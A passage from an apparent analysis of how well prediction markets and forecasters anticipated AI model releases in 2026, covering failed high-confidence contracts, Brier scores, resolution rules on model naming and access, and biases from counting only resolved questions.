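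They also asked about events that had not happened yet, which avoids this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%. All the models predicted that the first score of 83% would come after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% that month. This resembles a release question, since a new model reached the score, but it is a single case.

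Given the same evidence, human participants correctly predicted whether an advance would occur for 73% of 100 AI-related events, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They scored 0.65 on dates and GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to constant errors of about four and six months respectively. Many of the events had already happened when the participants answered. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o was also far from the best model available in 2026.

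### Confident forecasts that failed

All six contracts below reached a probability of at least 85% in 2026. The scores for GPT-5.6 and for Astra by 3 September are based on the assumption that Polymarket required public access and applied that rule as written.

| Contract | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 by 31 March | 86% | Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 |
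| GPT-5.5 by 23 April | 93% | Public launch that day | 0.005 |
| Claude Mythos before 1 August (Kalshi) | 92% | The public got Claude Fable 5 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 by 30 June | 93.5% | Limited preview on 26 June, public on 9 July | 0.87 |
| Astra by 3 September | 85.5% | Selected organisations that day, subscribers the next | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 before 1 October (Kalshi) | 88% | Public launch on 4 September | 0.014 |

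If these probabilities had been well calibrated, five or six of the contracts should have paid out, but only two did. In the other four cases, the company launched something relevant before the deadline, but the contract did not pay out because of the model's name or who could use it. Traders who had correctly interpreted the news about the launch still lost nearly everything they had staked.

This sample is biased, because confident failures attract more attention than most confident successes. The price for GPT-5.6 comes from *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026), a page that is not very reliable, since it also labels the market as settled on 10 June, before even the preview. But the failures have so much in common that selection alone probably doesn't explain them.

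The GPT-5.5 contract is an example of a good forecast when neither the model's name nor access to it is in question. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the contract stood at 64% a week before the deadline and rose to 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The contract for 30 April was already at 89% a week earlier. OpenAI had been releasing a new model every month or two, so traders needed the leak only to work out the day.

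### Models that came late or never

GPT-5 and GPT-6 were both eventually released, so any accuracy figure based on them leaves out the worst outcome for a release forecast, which is that the model never comes out. Anyone who relied on the developers' plans expected Grok 5 too early, by an unknown number of months, and expected a release of Claude Opus 3.5 that never happened.

Polymarket's market on GPT-6.1 Astra, which also accepted later Astra models, opened on 4 September 2026 and soon showed a 29% chance of release by 31 October and 74% by 31 December. OpenAI then dropped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The October contract resolved No and the December contract resolved Yes, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.07. If only a model named GPT-6.1 Astra had counted, the 74% forecast would have scored 0.55.

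Those scores look good, but people had traded only a dollar when the page showed these prices, so the prices were closer to opening quotes than to a forecast that anyone had backed with money.

### Do forecasters lean early or late?

The two generations can't show whether the crowd is biased, since an unbiased crowd would also miss once in each direction half the time. They give slightly better evidence that it is overconfident. A launch should fall between the forecast's quartiles half the time, but neither model's launch did in the forecasts made about a year or more ahead. Even perfectly calibrated quartiles would miss both launches a quarter of the time.

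Contracts with close deadlines seem to predict releases too early, judging by the confident forecasts above that proved wrong. This is probably because traders react to evidence of a launch and allow too little for the other conditions in the contract's rules. Forecasts can also be too late. In August, Polymarket's median date for GPT-6 was 16 October, six weeks after the actual release, and much of that error came from doubt about whether the model would be called GPT-6.

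Counting only resolved questions can make forecasters look too pessimistic about release dates. A question about a model's release date resolves when the model comes out, so models released earlier than forecast are already in the record, while delayed models are still missing from it. The effect can be large. Of 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Not all of these were date questions, and some may not yet have been due, but counting only the 69 leaves out more than a third of the questions.

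Thin trading mostly adds noise, but it can also hide a bias. A trader who thinks a distant contract is overpriced by ten cents has to tie up money for months to bet against it and may not get a fair price, so the error can persist until the deadline is close. Prices then become more accurate as the question gets easier, and a record built from final prices includes only these more accurate ones.

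A better record would store every forecast at fixed times, such as 180, 90, 30 and 7 days before each deadline, and would still count a question if the company cancels the model. Hari does part of this by saving the panel's forecasts before the contracts settle, so that nobody can drop the bad ones. A similar record of market prices would also need to include the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, because a 57% that could equally have been 46% or 68% should not count as a precise forecast.
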